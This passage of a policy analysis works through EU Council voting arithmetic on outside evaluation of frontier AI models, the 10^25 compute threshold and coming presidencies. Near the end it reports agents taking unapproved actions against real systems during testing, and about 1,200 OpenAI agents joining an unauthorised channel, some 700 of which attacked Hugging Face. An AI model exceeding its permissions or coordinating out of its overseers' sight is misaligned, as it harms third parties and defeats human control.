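| More likely opponents: not on the call's list on 25 September; Italy opposed binding rules in 2023, and Polish politicians were open to delaying the Act in 2025 | Italy, Poland | 2 | 21.7 |
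| Unknown | The other 16 | 16 | 25.6 |

The seven likely supporters need eight more states, with 46% of the EU's population, to reach a qualified majority. With France and Germany, they would have nine states and 52.7% of the population, and would still need six more states with at least 12.3%. Belgium, Czechia, Greece, Portugal, Romania and Sweden would be enough, since together they have about 16%.

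If France and Germany both joined Italy and Poland in opposing the proposal, the four could block it with 55% of the population, whatever the smaller states wanted. The smaller states would matter most if only one of France and Germany opposed it. Germany, Italy and Poland have 40% of the population, and France, Italy and Poland have 37%. As in November 2023, either trio would have enough of the population to block the proposal but would need one more state, which could be any other member.

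Germany and France are therefore the pivotal governments, and their recent records are mixed. Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the call at its launch, but in the same year Germany got machinery moved out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. At the G7 summit in June, Macron urged wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, SecurityWeek reported. On 2 December, three weeks after the Paris Declaration, the French presidency published a separate call for European technological leadership and announced a public-private initiative for "sovereign" AI research, according to the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). France seems to want both safety rules and a strong European industry, so its support would depend largely on whether the evaluations covered Mistral.

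The same governments are in a better position to defend the existing rules. The eight EU countries that signed at the launch have about 37.5% of the EU population, just over the 35% needed to block a law, such as one removing the duty to test models. Without Germany, they would have only 19%. Even if France replaced Germany, they would have 34.1% and need one more state with about Slovakia's population.

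Several things could overturn these estimates. A published position from Berlin or Paris would be better evidence than a signature on a general statement. Learning which states signed the call later could move some out of the unknown group. France, Italy, Poland and Spain are all due to hold national elections in 2027, and a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's signature. The proposal's wording would also matter, since a government might support outside evaluation in principle but object to the cost or to who chooses the evaluators.

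### Who could change the compute threshold?

The obvious alternative to the current threshold of 10^25 operations is 10^26, which was in the Council's 2023 mandate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 California law also uses 10^26 to define frontier models, and that outside estimates put all of Mistral's models below that level at the end of July 2026. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore have freed Mistral from the presumption, although the Commission could still have designated its models individually.

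France is the most likely to support a higher computing threshold, since it objected in early 2024 that 10^25 was too low. Germany and Italy might agree, because they shared its concerns in 2023. The seven likely supporters of outside evaluation are the most likely to oppose a higher threshold, but this is a weaker guess because the September call mentions capability thresholds, not computing power. The positions of Poland and the 16 other states are unknown.

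The voting arithmetic is different for the threshold because the Commission can change it by delegated act, which the Council can veto only if 20 states with 65% of the EU's population object.

| Commission's decision | Likely objectors | What they would need for a veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the threshold | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain (7 states, 19%) | 13 more states with another 46% |
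| Lower the threshold | France, Germany, Italy (3 states, 47%) | 17 more states with another 18% |

If Germany joined the objectors to a higher threshold, the 25 states other than France and Italy would have 71.5%, enough for a veto. They would need Poland as well as Germany, because without Poland their share would fall to 63.1%, which is too little.

A lower threshold would be just as hard to veto, because the three governments that nearly stopped binding rules in 2023 would have to persuade 17 others to object. The Commission is therefore the pivotal actor. Smaller states that care about the threshold would do best to argue their case while the Commission consults national experts, or to seek a veto in the Parliament.

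This analysis would change if the Commission put the new threshold into an ordinary amendment. A proposal to raise it would then need a majority in favour, and the seven likely opponents could block it with Germany's help (37.5%). Without Germany, they would need about another 16% from other states.

### How much is a signature worth?

Signing either text committed a government to almost nothing. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the September call contains no obligations or possible sanctions, and described it as a promise to make rules (Eriksen 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). Morten Goodwin, an AI professor at the University of Agder, added that the leaders' signatures do not control what an American company develops (Eriksen 2026). The French safety group CeSIA similarly complained that the Paris Declaration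 sets no shared limits on risk.

In June 2026 the US State Department named nearly three dozen countries that had committed to "pro-growth policies" over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI and chips. Norway, which launched the September call with Finland, has joined it to strengthen its economic security, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Joining does not mean signing the AI declaration, but Norway's membership shows that a government can want both controls on frontier models and close ties with the country that builds most of them.

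The EU governments' support for simplification is weaker evidence against the call. They all backed the drive to reduce paperwork, but the 2026 amendment did not change the duties to test and secure models. A government can want fewer forms for makers of recruitment software and more testing of the largest models without contradicting itself. Denmark and the Netherlands have argued for lighter burdens on ordinary companies without opposing strong European supervision.

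A more serious reason for doubt is that most frontier developers are American. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, SecurityWeek reported. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit that followed, von der Leyen argued that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely. Small countries have no developer of their own to fall back on, and a government that fears losing access may hesitate to vote for rules that annoy Washington or give companies a reason to delay releasing their models in Europe.

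Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, concludes that states without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI. He argues that enforcement against American developers is politically fragile, and that no international agreement can bind a US government that treats control over AI as a strategic necessity.

Whether Leicht is right depends partly on whether European rules change the models themselves. When the EU tightened its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems worldwide because running two versions was expensive. Schwab and colleagues cite the researcher Christoph, who doubts this will happen with AI because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers. Another researcher, Iradukunda, replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which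 would be costly to customise for each market.

The second argument seems stronger for outside evaluation. If an evaluator finds a dangerous capability and the company fixes it, users outside Europe also benefit, unless the company ships an unfixed version elsewhere. But the company could avoid the test by not releasing the model in the EU.

One reason to think the coalition could hold is that the incidents of 2026 made the risks harder to dismiss. Schwab and colleagues report that in July the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases in which AI agents took unapproved action against real systems or people during testing. According to Perspektif, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had joined an unauthorised message channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

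These incidents support some demands more than others. The agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so a duty to test before release would not have prevented the attack. Better containment would have been more relevant, as would shutdown mechanisms and fast incident reports, both of which the Paris Declaration covers. Outside evaluators might have noticed weak containment, but more testing could create more opportunities for such accidents. A government responding to the incidents might therefore find it easier to build a majority for secure testing than for testing by outside evaluators.

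The other reason is self-interest. Countries without a frontier developer bear the risks of models built elsewhere, by companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they can neither license nor tax. A common EU rule gives Estonia or Latvia a power that neither could exercise alone. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. If the smaller states let that duty lapse, they would have no obvious replacement.

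### Who will chair any talks?

Ireland holds the Council presidency until the end of December 2026. Lithuania follows in the first half of 2027 and Greece in the second. Ireland has too little time left to negotiate a new law, and neither Lithuania nor Greece signed the September call at its launch. The 2026 amendment took about seven months under an urgent deadline. Even at that speed, a proposal made in early 2027 would reach its last round of negotiations under Greece. Research suggests the presidency has the most influence in that round. A slower negotiation would pass to Italy, which takes over in January 2028 and opposed binding rules in 2023.

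Lithuania may come under friendly pressure from its neighbours. Norway will chair digital cooperation between the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 and has made the safety of the most advanced models its top priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced this at a ministers' meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November, and the ministry plans to follow up the September call. Urke reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026) that the Norwegian government is also preparing a national AI safety strategy.

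Norway is not in the EU and has no vote in the Council. The six EU members in the Nordic-Baltic group (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden) have only about 6% of the EU's population, so the group is more useful for writing a joint proposal early, as Denmark and 13 other governments did in 2020, than for winning votes. If Lithuania helped write it, Lithuania would already know the text well when chairing the Council. There is no sign yet that the group has drafted anything on the AI Act.

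The Nordic and Baltic ministers also agreed in Copenhagen that their region relies too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. This could eventually make them more willing to regulate foreign developers, but reducing that dependence will take years.

Governments may prefer to negotiate outside the EU first. Uuk reports that the Commission is renewing its push for a global AI agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that the US midterm elections have weakened President Trump's opposition. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker such an agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Finland and the Netherlands have signed both declarations, so they could help connect these talks with the Council's. But a long global negotiation would give reluctant governments a reason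 to postpone changing EU law.

Another option is to strengthen enforcement, which needs no new law. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and the think tank Pour Demain wrote to the EU's heads of government, joined by two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked for full enforcement of the existing rules and enough technical capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. They also asked the EU to support Canada's proposed "Technology Stability Board" for AI. Governments could pay for more specialists at the AI Office without agreeing on new duties for developers. That would suit a coalition large enough to defend the rules but not to extend them.
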